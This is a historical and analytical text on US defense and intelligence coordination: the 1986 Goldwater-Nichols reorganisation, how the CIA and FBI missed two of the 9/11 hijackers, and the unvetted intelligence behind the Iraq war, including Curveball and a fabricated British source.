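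The Pentagon replied that it needed no "drastic, fundamental changes", the Los Angeles Times reported in October 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Navy Secretary John Lehman opposed the reformers, and the commandant of the Marine Corps warned that an early draft of the bill would endanger the country's security. The opponents were partly protecting their own authority, but they also argued that a single powerful officer might weaken civilian control by hiding military disagreements from the president, who would then have fewer real choices.

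The reformers made some concessions. The staff study had proposed abolishing the Joint Chiefs, but the final act kept them. It also barred the Joint Staff from operating as a general staff over all the armed forces, an arrangement some legislators had feared since the 1940s. The Senate passed its version 95–0, and President Reagan signed the act on October 1, 1986.

### What the act changed

The act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser to the president, the NSC and the secretary of defense. Previously, the chiefs had advised them as a committee. The chairman must still consult the other chiefs, who may also give their own advice, and pass on their disagreements. The act also created a vice chairman and put the Joint Staff under the chairman alone, so a service chief could no longer delay the staff's work by withholding agreement.

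The chain of command now runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commander, the head of a unified or specified command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass on orders but does not command anyone. The *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* is intended, according to its preamble, to give commanders authority "fully commensurate" with their responsibility. They can organise the forces assigned to them, direct joint training and supply, and suspend subordinates from any service. The services recruit, train and equip the forces but do not direct them in battle.

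The third change was to officers' careers. An officer normally has to complete a joint assignment, a post dealing with more than one service, before becoming a general or admiral. The law allows waivers, for example for doctors and some scientists. Each service must also promote officers with Joint Staff experience at least as often as officers with experience on its own headquarters staff. Promotion boards that consider officers with joint experience must include someone chosen by the chairman.

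Suppose, with invented figures, that a promising colonel has a 10% chance of becoming a general if she spends the next few years in a job her own service values, and a 6% chance if she goes to the Joint Staff, where her service's leaders no longer see her work. Before 1986, she had good reason to refuse the joint post. Under the act, she would need a waiver to become a general without joint service, so refusing the post might cut her chance to 1%. The joint post would then be the better choice, even if she still thought her own service was the only one that mattered.

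The rule also gives each service a reason to send its best officers to joint organisations. A service could once send the officers it could most easily spare, but now it cannot easily promote its best colonels to general if it keeps them out of joint posts. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* lists better officers in joint organisations among the system's aims.

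However, the rule rewards time spent in a joint post, so an officer can meet the requirement while defending her own service at every meeting.

### Did it work?

Supporters of the act usually cite the invasion of Panama first. In December 1989 the regional commander put one general, the head of the XVIII Airborne Corps, in charge of all the invading forces, conventional and special. Planners had left that corps headquarters out of the Grenada invasion. The Panama operation went far more smoothly, but its planners had worked on it for well over a year and about half of the troops were already stationed there, so better preparation could account for much of the difference.

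In the 1991 Gulf War, Schwarzkopf commanded about half a million Americans from all the services, and one Air Force general planned most of the air campaign. Yet Navy carriers could not receive the daily list of air missions electronically, so aircraft had to deliver it. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor argued in *The Generals' War* (1995) that the Army and Marines had largely fought separate ground wars and that poor coordination had helped Iraqi forces escape. The United States also had more than five months to assemble its forces, good bases in Saudi Arabia and a much weaker enemy.

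The Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute later contrasted the military's high prestige with its poor reputation a decade earlier. This is weak evidence that the act worked, because victories, higher spending in the 1980s and better recruits could all have raised the military's standing. Congress also applied the law to every service at once, so there is no unreformed service to compare with the others.

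The data on officers are also hard to interpret. Promotion rates for Joint Staff officers rose after 1986, and joint posts became more attractive. But the law required the services to promote these officers at certain rates, so the figures reflect compliance as well as the officers' ability. Compliance was also incomplete. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that one in four of the previous year's promotions to general or admiral had relied on a waiver.

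The case for crediting the act is strongest for clearer command in the field, since commanders in Panama and the Gulf visibly used the authority it gave them. The case that it repaired the failures of the early 1980s is weaker. When the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed the act in 2015, its chairman recalled the committee's finding that these failures, including the one in Iran, were largely due to the services' resistance to working together. Holloway's group, however, had found many other problems with the Iran rescue mission.

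The act also has critics. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argued that competition between services gives civilians better information and encourages new weapons, which is close to Landau's case for overlap. The historian Richard Kohn thought that the strengthened chairman, particularly Colin Powell, had gained too much influence over elected leaders. Headquarters also grew. Congress's auditors found in 2013 that authorised positions at the regional commands they examined had risen by about half since 2001, to roughly 10,100, although two wars and a new command for Africa explain some of the increase.

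Rivalry over procurement survived because each service still draws up its own budget. In 2008 the same auditors found that the services sponsored most proposals for new military capabilities, and that the joint review process had approved almost all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016) describes Congress again debating whether to reform the Defense Department. Congress then loosened the career rules by shortening the standard joint tour to two years and widening the range of posts that count as joint duty.

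### Attempts to copy it for civilian agencies

In 2008 the Project on National Security Reform, which Locher also led, published the most ambitious civilian version, *Forging a New Shield*. The report proposed teams from several departments with authority to manage particular problems, budgets organised around missions, and a corps of national security professionals whose promotion would depend partly on work outside their own agencies. It also recommended that Congress set up committees that could oversee the whole effort.

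Little of this became law. In 2009 President Obama merged the White House staffs for national and homeland security, in line with part of the plan. President Bush had already ordered a programme in 2007 to train security officials across departments, but it faded. A 2010 bill would have created a broader system of education and rotation, but Congress did not pass it. In 2012 Congress approved a much smaller rotation scheme, limited at first to emergency management and to stabilisation and reconstruction abroad. The intelligence agencies went further after the 2004 reform, with their own joint-duty rule.

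The military model depended on conditions that civilian agencies lack. All four services answer to one secretary, and one committee in each chamber of Congress writes most of the law that governs them. The State, Justice and Homeland Security departments have separate heads, and several committees oversee them. A rule requiring them to cooperate would therefore need the consent of many legislators who gain influence from the existing divisions.

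Military and civilian careers also differ. The armed forces move officers every few years, promote them through central boards and employ enough of them to keep some in training. Most civil servants apply for particular jobs and can remain in one agency for decades, so threatening to withhold promotion does little to move those who are content where they are. The State Department also has far fewer people to spare, and lending a diplomat to another agency may leave an embassy post empty.

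### Changes since 2025

The chain of command established in 1986 remains in law, but the Trump administration has tested other parts of the system. The act requires a chairman to have served as vice chairman, service chief or combatant commander, unless the president waives the rule in the national interest. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman and chose Dan Caine, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had held none of those posts, to replace him. Trump used the waiver, and the Senate confirmed Caine that April.

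In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of at least 20% in the number of active-duty four-star generals and admirals, and in June the Pentagon moved Greenland from European Command to Northern Command. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2025 that senior officers were preparing a larger plan to merge Northern and Southern Command and place the commands for Europe, Africa and the Middle East under a new headquarters. The merger would end the division of North and South America between two commands, but the new headquarters would add a layer of command between the secretary of defense and the commanders in the other three regions.

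## The CIA and the FBI before September 11

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two Saudi members of al-Qaeda, helped hijack American Airlines Flight 77 and crash it into the Pentagon on September 11, 2001. CIA officers had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa, and since March 2000 that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI learned both facts only in late August 2001.

The inspectors general of the Justice Department and the CIA, who investigate failings within their own organizations, later reconstructed the case. The Justice Department's report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), examined the FBI, and the CIA's, *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), examined the CIA. Hardly any of the people involved remembered the crucial days, so much of the evidence consists of computer records showing who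 opened which document and when.

### A visa and an unsent message

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications connected with a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The communications showed that several members of an "operational cadre", including men called Khalid and Nawaf, planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The NSA's files contained Nawaf's surname, al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to search them. It sent its reports to the CIA, FBI headquarters and the FBI's New York office.

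CIA officers identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar. As he passed through Dubai, they obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. He had listed New York as his destination on the visa application. In Kuala Lumpur, surveillance teams photographed him meeting other suspected al-Qaeda members. On January 8 he and two companions flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them.

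Four FBI employees were then on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit, which tracked al-Qaeda. On January 5 one of them, an agent, read the cables about the visa and began drafting a message to FBI headquarters and the New York office. Only a supervisor could release it. That afternoon a CIA desk officer, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, added a note asking him to hold off "for now". Eight days later the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go" or needed rewriting. Investigators found no reply, and nobody sent the message.

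About three hours after adding the note, the same desk officer told several CIA stations by cable that someone had copied Mihdhar's travel documents and passed them "to the FBI for further investigation". She later said a colleague must have told her this, but she could not remember who.

The FBI learned some of what the CIA knew. A CIA officer posted to FBI headquarters briefed two supervisors there on Mihdhar's journey, then emailed colleagues a record of exactly what he had said, in case the FBI later complained. He did not mention the visa in the email, although he had read about it. The FBI included the Malaysia meeting in a briefing for its director but did not enter it in any database that agents could search.

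The two inspectors general disagree about what went wrong. The CIA's investigators thought the message stayed in draft because it was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing, while the Justice Department's investigators could not determine the reason. The CIA's investigators could not confirm whether the FBI had received the visa information by some other route, and the Justice Department's investigators found no evidence that it had. The Justice Department's team did not have full access to CIA staff and documents, and the CIA's team did not systematically interview people at other agencies.

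### Los Angeles and San Diego

In early March 2000, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that one of Mihdhar's companions was Hazmi, and that he had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Mihdhar had been on the same flight, but American officials did not learn this until August 2001. Another station replied that it had read the cable "with interest". The desk officer who had followed the Malaysia meeting had moved on to other work. Nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on the State Department's watchlist, which consular and border officers used to stop suspected terrorists.

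The CIA Office of Inspector General found that between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. They included field officers, analysts, managers, and staff on loan from the NSA and the FBI. If each of 55 readers had independently had a 5% chance of alerting the FBI, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 94%. None succeeded, so either each reader was very unlikely to act or their decisions were not independent. The cable reporting that the FBI already had the documents would have given every later reader the same reason to do nothing.

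The two men settled in San Diego, where they used their real names to rent an apartment, open bank accounts, buy a car and take flying lessons. In May 2000 they moved into the home of an FBI informant. He mentioned his two young Saudi lodgers to the agent who handled him, but gave only their first names. The agent did not ask for more, and no FBI rule required him to. Mihdhar left the country in June. Hazmi stayed, and later lived with Hani Hanjour, who would fly Flight 77 into the Pentagon.

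In October 2000 al-Qaeda suicide bombers killed 17 American sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. FBI agents in New York led the investigation and badly wanted to find a man known as Khallad, who had supposedly directed the attack. In January 2001 a CIA officer showed two of the photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting to an informant whom the CIA and FBI handled jointly. The informant was 90% sure that one of them showed Khallad. It actually showed Hazmi, although Khallad had also attended the meeting. Even this mistaken identification should have drawn attention to Mihdhar, because it placed him with a man wanted for the *Cole* bombing.

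The FBI did not learn of the identification. Its agent on the spot spoke none of the informant's languages and relied on the reports the CIA distributed to other agencies. He thought they contained everything the informant had said, but the identification appeared only in an internal CIA cable. The 9/11 Commission noted that the two officers were friends and treated the episode as an example of how agencies can fail to share information despite goodwill on both sides.

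### The wall

Inside the FBI, criminal agents gathered evidence for trials while intelligence agents tried to learn what al-Qaeda was doing. Restrictions known as the "wall" limited what information the intelligence side could pass to criminal agents and prosecutors.

The "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which lets a special court authorise wiretaps and searches when there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary warrant requires probable cause of a crime. Judges did not want prosecutors to use FISA to avoid the ordinary rules, so they allowed its results as evidence only if the "primary purpose" of the surveillance had been to collect intelligence. If prosecutors appeared to be running an intelligence investigation, a court could refuse to authorise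 the surveillance or exclude the evidence from trial.

In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures for contacts between the FBI and prosecutors. The procedures did not forbid FBI agents to talk to each other. The FBI had to notify the Justice Department's Criminal Division when facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise agents on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct the surveillance or appear to control the investigation. The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, whose lawyers submitted applications to the FISA court, oversaw these contacts.

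FBI staff treated the procedures as much stricter than they were. They understood from the intelligence policy office that any conversation with prosecutors might lose them a warrant, and a senior FBI official warned agents that contacting prosecutors without the office's permission would be a "career stopper". The FBI consulted prosecutors far less often, even when the procedures required it. Between 1995 and 1997 it also began separating its own criminal and intelligence agents. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that headquarters staff were generally not familiar with the 1995 procedures.

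The restrictions tightened after the Justice Department told the FISA court in 2000 about errors in roughly 100 applications, many of which had wrongly described criminal and intelligence teams as separate. The court began to require FBI staff who read FISA material to certify that they understood they needed the court's approval before passing it to criminal investigators. It also required the NSA to mark any report based on FISA material. Checking each report would have delayed delivery, so the NSA put a warning on all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI. Agents then needed permission from the NSA's lawyers to share even reports that were not based on FISA material.

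Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, had warned in December 1995 that the arrangement was "inherently and in actuality very dangerous". In 2002 the appeals court for FISA cases ruled that the 1978 law had never required such a separation.

The wall did not prevent the CIA from telling the FBI's intelligence agents about a visa, so it does not explain the unsent message of January 2000. The wall mattered more in the summer of 2001.

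### The New York meeting, June 11, 2001

In May 2001 an FBI headquarters analyst working on the *Cole* case obtained three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs from a CIA officer on loan to the FBI. She wanted to know whether they showed Fahd al-Quso, a *Cole* suspect whom New York agents had questioned in Yemen. On June 11 she showed the photographs to the agents at a meeting in New York. A CIA analyst and an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA also attended.

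The agents asked why the photographs had been taken and whether there were others. The headquarters analyst knew little beyond Mihdhar's name and the place and approximate date of the photographs. She had also found the NSA reports linking him to the suspected terrorist facility, but the NSA's warning kept her from sharing them with criminal agents. The New York office had received those reports eighteen months earlier, and its agents knew the facility from investigating al-Qaeda's 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa.

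According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and the identification of Khallad. He told the agents only that Mihdhar had a Saudi passport. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The headquarters analyst said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers.

One agent recalled the meeting turning into an argument about the wall. The three analysts remembered it as calm, although the one from FBI headquarters said her conversations with the agents became heated after the other two left. Nobody had prepared an agenda, and neither she nor the agent did much over the next two months to get the missing answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new American visa, and on July 4 he landed in New York.

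### The search

The FBI analyst on loan to the CIA had also been reviewing the Malaysia files when her other work allowed. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and checked the two men's travel with a customs official, who told her that Mihdhar had arrived in July and had apparently not left. She told FBI headquarters the next day. On August 24 the State Department added both men to its watchlist, but they were already in the country. Airlines did not check domestic passengers against that list, and the aviation authority's own no-fly list had only 12 names.

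The headquarters analyst told New York by phone that the search was somewhat urgent, but then marked her written request "routine", the lowest of three levels. A criminal agent on the *Cole* case asked to take part. She replied that the wall prevented it and told him to delete his copy of the request because it contained NSA information. He wrote back that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand. According to the NSA, it had approved sharing its information by August 28, but on August 29 the analyst was still telling New York that criminal agents could not see it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that the agents could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* investigation.

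The FBI's New York office gave the search for Mihdhar to an agent who had never handled an intelligence investigation. He worked on another urgent case until September 4. He then asked immigration officers to look out for Mihdhar, but described him as a potential witness and did not tick the box for terrorism. He checked Marriott hotels in New York because Mihdhar had named a Marriott as his destination. On September 10 he drafted a request for the Los Angeles office to check hotel and airline records, and the request went out the next day.

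There was also a way around the wall that nobody noticed. In his June visa application, Mihdhar had falsely denied ever having been to the United States. The FBI had received the application without intelligence restrictions, so it could have been the basis for an ordinary criminal case.

### Two warnings inside the FBI

The FBI also failed to pass information between its own offices. On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation colleges to prepare for attacks on civil aircraft. He asked headquarters to have FBI offices contact such colleges and to discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, he was thinking of people who might plant a bomb or tamper with an aircraft, and he knew of no specific plot, so he too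 marked his memo "routine". The FBI neither analysed the theory nor shared it with other agencies before September 11. Most of the people named on the memo never saw it, because the FBI's computer system did not alert them.

In August a flight school in Minnesota reported Zacarias Moussaoui to the FBI. He was a French student with little flying experience who wanted to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Agents arrested him for overstaying his permitted visit and sought permission to search his laptop. FBI headquarters did not think it could connect him with a foreign power, as FISA required, and never asked the Justice Department lawyers who handled such applications. The Justice Department's inspector general found no intentional misconduct and judged the grounds for a warrant unclear. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, heard about Moussaoui in late August, before the FBI's acting director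 did.

### Was the CIA hoarding information?

The CIA's Bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 formal messages to other agencies between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, most of them to the FBI. This makes it hard to argue that the unit generally hoarded information, in the sense of deliberately withholding it for its own advantage.

The CIA Office of Inspector General put most of the blame on excessive work, unclear duties and bad management. Most of the unit's officers lacked the experience and training they needed. The CIA had reminded its field offices in December 1999 to report suspected terrorists for the watchlist, but it had no working system for making sure they did. The investigators found no misconduct but recommended that a board review the performance of several managers. Porter Goss, then head of the CIA, declined to convene one.

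The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that nobody had defined the duties of the FBI employees on loan to the CIA. Some CIA officers expected them to pick out whatever the FBI needed from the cables. The employees did not see this as their job, and they worried that CIA colleagues would treat them as moles. One CIA officer told investigators that the agency was not going to "spoon feed" the FBI. A CIA employee posted to the FBI's New York office used the same phrase about his own role. He thought his job was to make reports available in a secure room for agents to read, but many of the agents thought he was bringing them everything relevant. Both CIA employees left it to the FBI to find what it needed, though neither was hiding anything.

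In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart argues that the main problem was the agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War. She counts 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and attributes them more to the agencies' structures, cultures and incentives than to individual mistakes. For example, CIA officers had never been in the habit of watchlisting people, and the FBI rewarded agents for solving crimes. She also found that the government fully carried out only 35 of the 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence made in studies published between 1991 and 2001. This is good evidence that the agencies resisted reform, but weaker evidence about Mihdhar and Hazmi, because some of the neglected advice may have been poor and much of it would not have affected their case.

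Some former officials think that the CIA withheld the information deliberately. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, said in an interview released in 2011 that the CIA had probably tried to recruit the two men and then concealed the attempt. He acknowledged that he had no proof. He reasoned that the CIA usually sent him even minor reports on al-Qaeda, so it must have decided not to tell him about these two. Tenet and two other former CIA officials publicly rejected the accusation.

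Mark Rossini, one of the FBI agents on loan to the Bin Laden unit, has given a different explanation. He said that when he asked about the unsent message, a CIA officer told him that the next attack would come in Southeast Asia and that the matter was not the FBI's business. If so, this was an ordinary dispute over jurisdiction, with no recruitment involved. But all the FBI employees on loan, including Rossini, had told the Justice Department's investigators that they did not recall knowing about the visa at the time. Rossini later said that he had kept quiet because of pressure from the CIA. His credibility is also open to question because in 2008, in an unrelated case, he pleaded guilty to searching FBI files without authorisation.

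The best evidence for deliberate withholding is the note on the draft, which shows that someone told the agent to wait. The CIA officer's careful record of a briefing that left out the visa is also suspicious. But a plan to withhold information would have been hard to keep secret when FBI employees could read the cables at their own desks. The conduct of the deputy chief named in the note fits neither account easily. In May 2001, by then on loan to FBI headquarters, he reread the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and apparently told nobody at the FBI. But he also pressed the CIA to re-examine the Malaysia meeting, and in July he asked it to send the FBI the identification of Khallad, which it did on August 30.

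No public document shows an attempt to recruit either man. The records are at least as consistent with a temporary hold that busy people forgot about as with a plot, but they do not explain why the deputy chief would have wanted the hold.

Even if the CIA withheld the visa information on purpose, this would explain only part of the failure. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General identified five opportunities for the FBI to learn about the two men: the cables of early 2000, their stay in San Diego, the photograph identification of January 2001, the discussions of May and June 2001, and the search that August. The CIA's silence contributed directly to the FBI missing three of these. In San Diego the FBI did not ask its own informant enough questions, and by the time of the August search it had the information it needed.

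### Would better sharing have stopped the attacks?

The CIA's investigators thought that earlier watchlisting could have kept Mihdhar from re-entering the country in July 2001, and that surveillance of the two men might have revealed their flight training, their money and their links to other plotters. This is plausible, since Hazmi was living with one of the four pilots by early 2001. The 9/11 Commission judged that investigators starting on August 23 would have needed luck as well as skill to find the men in time. It concluded that agents who found them could have detained both on immigration grounds or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, which might have derailed the plot. It rejected the view of some FBI witnesses that agents could only have followed Mihdhar onto the plane.

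Several scholars doubt that sharing was the main problem. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote on intelligence failure, argued in a 2004 review of the Commission's report that governments find it almost impossible to act effectively against a kind of attack that has never happened before. Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, has argued that the Commission exaggerated what better organisation could have achieved, although he was partly defending his former colleagues.

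Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) makes the most specific objection, that pooling what the agencies already had would not have been enough. Dahl compared successful surprise attacks with ones that intelligence helped to prevent. He found that officials rarely act on general warnings, but do act when they have precise information about a particular plot and are willing to believe it. In his view, the United States had plenty of general warnings about al-Qaeda in 2001 but had not collected enough precise information, especially at home.

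This argument is hardest to make about Mihdhar and Hazmi, because the CIA had their names and the FBI had an informant in the house where they lived. But nothing in the files described the plot. Sharing the files would have given the FBI two suspects to follow and up to 18 months to find out what they were planning.

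## Unvetted intelligence on Iraq, 2002–2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing chiefly that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Searchers found nothing like the arsenal the two governments had described. False reports about Iraq had reached the top of both governments, some before anyone had checked them properly and one after investigators had dismissed its source as a liar. The failure before September 11 was different, because true reports about two of the hijackers had not reached the people who needed them.

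### From source to assessment

An intelligence report should pass two checks. The service that collects it vets the source, including his motives and whether a hostile service controls him. Analysts then check whether the content is consistent and technically plausible. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report, treats both checks as necessary. A source who knows the relevant engineering may convince an analyst with a false account if the analyst never checks where he was working at the time.

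Analysts then draft an assessment and review it with other agencies. The most formal American version is the National Intelligence Estimate, in which an agency can record its dissent. U.S. agencies completed one on Iraq's weapons in October 2002. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of agency heads and senior officials, approves the main assessments.

### The Pentagon policy office and al-Qaeda

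Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, ran an office that used intelligence but had no role in producing it. In early 2002 an analyst on loan to his office from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, found an old CIA report that Osama bin Laden had been trained by an Iraqi service. She asked military intelligence to circulate the underlying reports. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), a senior analyst replied that this "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, favoured overthrowing Saddam. The senior analyst also called the information old and "only a tid-bit", so he may have had professional as well as political reasons for objecting.

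That July, Wolfowitz told his special assistant to prepare a briefing on the alleged link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The assistant worked on it with the DIA analyst and another member of Feith's staff. Wolfowitz wanted them to drop the assumption that a secular government and religious extremists would never cooperate. The briefing did not cover Iraq's weapons programmes.

The three staff members reexamined raw reports and concluded that intelligence showed "cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship". Their list of "known" contacts included a meeting in Prague in April 2001 between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers. The Czech intelligence service had reported the meeting, but American agencies could not verify it and had come to doubt it.

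Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld heard the briefing on August 8, 2002, and sent Feith's staff to brief George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the intelligence community. A DIA analyst disagreed with more than half of the 26 points in a supporting memo. Tenet called the briefing "useful", but later told investigators that he had only wanted to end the meeting politely. He then had the analysts meet Feith's staff to discuss their differences. *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis* (2004), by Carl Levin, a Democratic senator highly critical of Feith, counts at least 32 changes that the staff requested to a draft intelligence paper. The agencies made 16 of them but kept their overall judgement.

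On September 16 the staff briefed Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. They included a slide they had left out of Tenet's briefing, on "fundamental problems" in the agencies' work. Tenet did not learn of this briefing until February 2004.

According to the slide, the agencies demanded courtroom proof and forgot that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when both sides have good reasons for secrecy. This is only partly right, because good secrecy makes a lack of evidence less telling but does not make it a reason to believe in the relationship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of close cooperation. Her chance of finding nothing solid is 70% if the two sides are cooperating and hiding it, and 95% if they are not cooperating. When she finds nothing solid, she should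 lower her estimate to about 16%.

In their own paper of January 2003, the agencies likened Iraq and al-Qaeda to "two independent actors trying to exploit each other". They accepted that the two had been in contact, but found no credible information that Iraq had known of the September 11 attacks in advance. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence of a collaborative operational relationship between them.

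Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, investigated the briefing and presented his findings to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2007. In the hearing record, *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), he describes the policy office's actions as legal and authorised but "inappropriate". He objected that the staff had given the White House their conclusions without making clear that the intelligence agencies disputed many of them. He did not judge which side was right about al-Qaeda.

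In *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA*, Feith replied that policy officials must be free to challenge analysts, and that a critique of the consensus was bound to differ from it. He could cite the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had unanimously found in 2004 that policymakers' questions improved the CIA's work. Some analysts told the committee that the questions had led them to information they had missed. The policy office added that Hadley and Libby already received the agencies' reports and knew that the Prague meeting was disputed.

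Feith's defence is convincing for the August meetings, where each side could answer the other. Wolfowitz had written that the aim was to "scrub one another's arguments". The defence is weaker for the September briefing, because the analysts did not know about it and could not reply. Hadley and Libby may have known that the CIA was sceptical in general without knowing which points the DIA had rejected a month earlier.

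Gimble's draft report noted that the Office of Special Plans, another part of Feith's organisation, had done none of this work, although journalists and politicians often blamed the office for it. Feith set up the office in August 2002 to plan for Iraq. Daniel Benjamin, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Michigan Public (2005) that the administration gave the office a vague name to avoid fuelling suspicion that it was determined to go to war.

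The briefing's influence is hard to judge. Levin argued that officials' public statements followed Feith's analysis more closely than the CIA's. But he also collected evidence that senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam well before the summer of 2002, so the briefing may have given them arguments without changing their minds.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which handles human sources. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, saying that he would not speak to Americans. Defense HUMINT still distributed almost 100 of his reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

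Defense HUMINT never tried to check whether Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that it was just a "conduit" and that validating sources was the analysts' job. CIA analysts studied the reports and found them detailed and technically plausible, but they assessed only the content, not his reliability. When a CIA operations officer later questioned his reliability, she recalled, the head of operations told her that analysts should make that judgement.

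Warning signs about Curveball appeared from the start. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA met him and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none, and that he seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. Another foreign intelligence service told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still tended to believe much of his story. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellite surveillance.

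The CIA did not share its operational messages about Curveball with analysts at other agencies. Those analysts received his claims without most of the reasons for doubting him, which is horizontal stovepiping. His case also differs from the Pentagon briefing because analysts had read his reports and believed them.

The October 2002 estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but these were only Curveball and three others who had supplied one report each. One of the three later recanted. Another had come to the DIA through an Iraqi exile group. Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts started using it again that July.

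In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division, asked a German intelligence representative over lunch for access to Curveball. Drumheller recalled being told that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny having said so. At a meeting on December 19, one of Drumheller's subordinates argued heatedly about Curveball with a CIA weapons analyst. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and wrote in his summary only that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their assessment of the source.

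On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball. Drumheller said he had warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, but neither remembered it. The WMD Commission could not establish exactly what had happened, but it found that the criticism became milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the CIA.

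Rivalry also played some part. Six days after the speech, a CIA office told Defense HUMINT it was worried that nobody had vetted Curveball. A Defense HUMINT official wrote to a colleague that "CIA is up to their old tricks" and accidentally sent the message to the CIA as well.

CIA officers first questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the wall. Investigators had also learned that he lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of its sites. The CIA thought he had lied to win asylum. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had wanted to bring down Saddam.

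### A new source in London

Two official inquiries examined a British case in which secrecy kept a report from the people best able to judge it. Lord Butler's review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction appeared in 2004, and Sir John Chilcot's much broader inquiry into the Iraq war in 2016.

In September 2002 the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. On September 11 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) issued a report from a new source who claimed that Iraq was stepping up production of chemical and biological agents. The next day the SIS chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, told Prime Minister Tony Blair about the source in person. Dearlove stressed how important the source might become but said the source was unproven.

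The Defence Intelligence Staff employed the government's specialists on such weapons, and some of them thought the draft dossier overstated the evidence. SIS did not let them see the new report because it wanted to protect the source. Senior managers judged the report themselves and decided it answered the specialists' concerns. Butler concluded that the managers should have arranged for the specialists to read it.

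A second report from the same source described chemical agents in glass containers. Chilcot found that by early October someone had pointed out that chemical munitions do not normally use glass, and that the 1996 thriller *The Rock* showed nerve agent in glass spheres. SIS concluded in February 2003 that the source had been lying, but it did not tell the prime minister's office and did not withdraw the reports until July, after the invasion.

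In Chilcot's view, Dearlove's personal intervention gave extra weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated. But the Joint Intelligence Committee already believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so the report probably did more to silence doubts about the dossier than to create that belief. The dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes, came from a different source.

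### The aluminium tubes

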